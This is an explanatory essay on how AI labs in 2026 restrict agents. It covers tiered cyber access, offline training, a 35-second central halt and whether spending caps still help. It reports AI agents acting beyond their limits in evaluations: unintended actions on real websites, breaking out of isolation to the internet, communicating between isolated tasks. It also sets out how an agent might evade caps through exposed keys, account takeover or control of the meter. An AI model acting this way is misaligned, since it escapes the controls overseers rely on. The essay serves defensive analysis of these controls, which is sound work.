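Suppliers of AI models have begun to check customers as well. A digest of OpenAI's announcements by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with three levels of access:

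- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware.
- People with authorisation to test systems by attacking them can get GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

An agent can't reach the third level just by opening a new account. But it could take over a verified user's account, or download and use an open model without any check.

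OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also recommends that governments legally require AI developers, companies that host models, and both organisational and individual users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule could leave fewer exposed keys and poorly protected servers for an agent to find. Unlike an identity check, it would apply even if the agent never tries to become a customer.

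### What the laboratories changed in 2026

After that summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules on internet access. Their new policies mostly restrict what can come in and how long a run can last, and do not rely on smaller budgets.

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the end of August it had resumed them under new rules, with no internet access by default. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report, says the suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

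In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On October 23, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved frontier training and evaluation offline. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. An agent can read a cloud provider's price list in such a copy, but it can't rent a server.

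OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. They found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, so an offline policy still needs repeated testing. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

The company's other main change was the central halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

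Even in a fast failure like the accounting agent's $50,000 loop, the 35 seconds needed to halt a job would allow only about another $490 of spending. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. Under rules it published in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to check whether a top-priority alert was false. Monitoring programs can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, which removes much of the delay if they detect the problem.

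These rules cover training and testing inside the companies. Customers' agents still use the live internet, where they can open accounts and receive payments, so an offline test is weak evidence of how often a released agent will do either. The companies can also reverse the rules. Anthropic describes its own as temporary, and companies may face more pressure to reverse them if offline training produces agents that are worse at using the web.

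### Whether a cap is still worth having

The case against caps is that they work only on agents too weak to evade them. An agent will stop when its money runs out unless it can open an account or find an exposed key, in which case it may continue indefinitely. A tight cap might even encourage an agent to seek outside resources, since they are worth more when it has few of its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November overview, summarises the company's protections as alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, a list that does not include resource caps.

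A cap alone seems insufficient in an open test, where an agent can acquire more resources. But an agent usually needs some resources to acquire more, so a cap limits how often it can try. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time. With $100, the agent can make ten attempts and has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. With $20, it can make two, and the chance falls to about 10%. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because 50 agents with $20 each can make 100 attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed.

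A cap can also help when another safeguard fails. If isolation fails in one run in 1,000, and in 80% of those failures the agent reaches its cap before it does serious harm, then serious harm occurs in one run in 5,000. But if half of the failures also give the agent control of the meter, the cap can help only in the other half, and serious harm occurs in about one run in 1,700.

That calculation depends on how separate the safeguards are. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists independent security controls among its lessons, and Anthropic acknowledges that its partner's tests relied largely on "a single layer of defense". For a resource cap to be independent, its meter should run on different machines from the sandbox, with different logins, and the people who can raise the cap should be able to do so without using a system the agent can reach.

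A cap of this kind is easy to apply and worth keeping, if only because it will still stop an agent stuck in an ordinary loop. But testers may treat it as a reason to relax other safeguards. They might give an agent live internet access because it has only $20 to spend, even though it could get more resources through a free account or an exposed key without spending anything.
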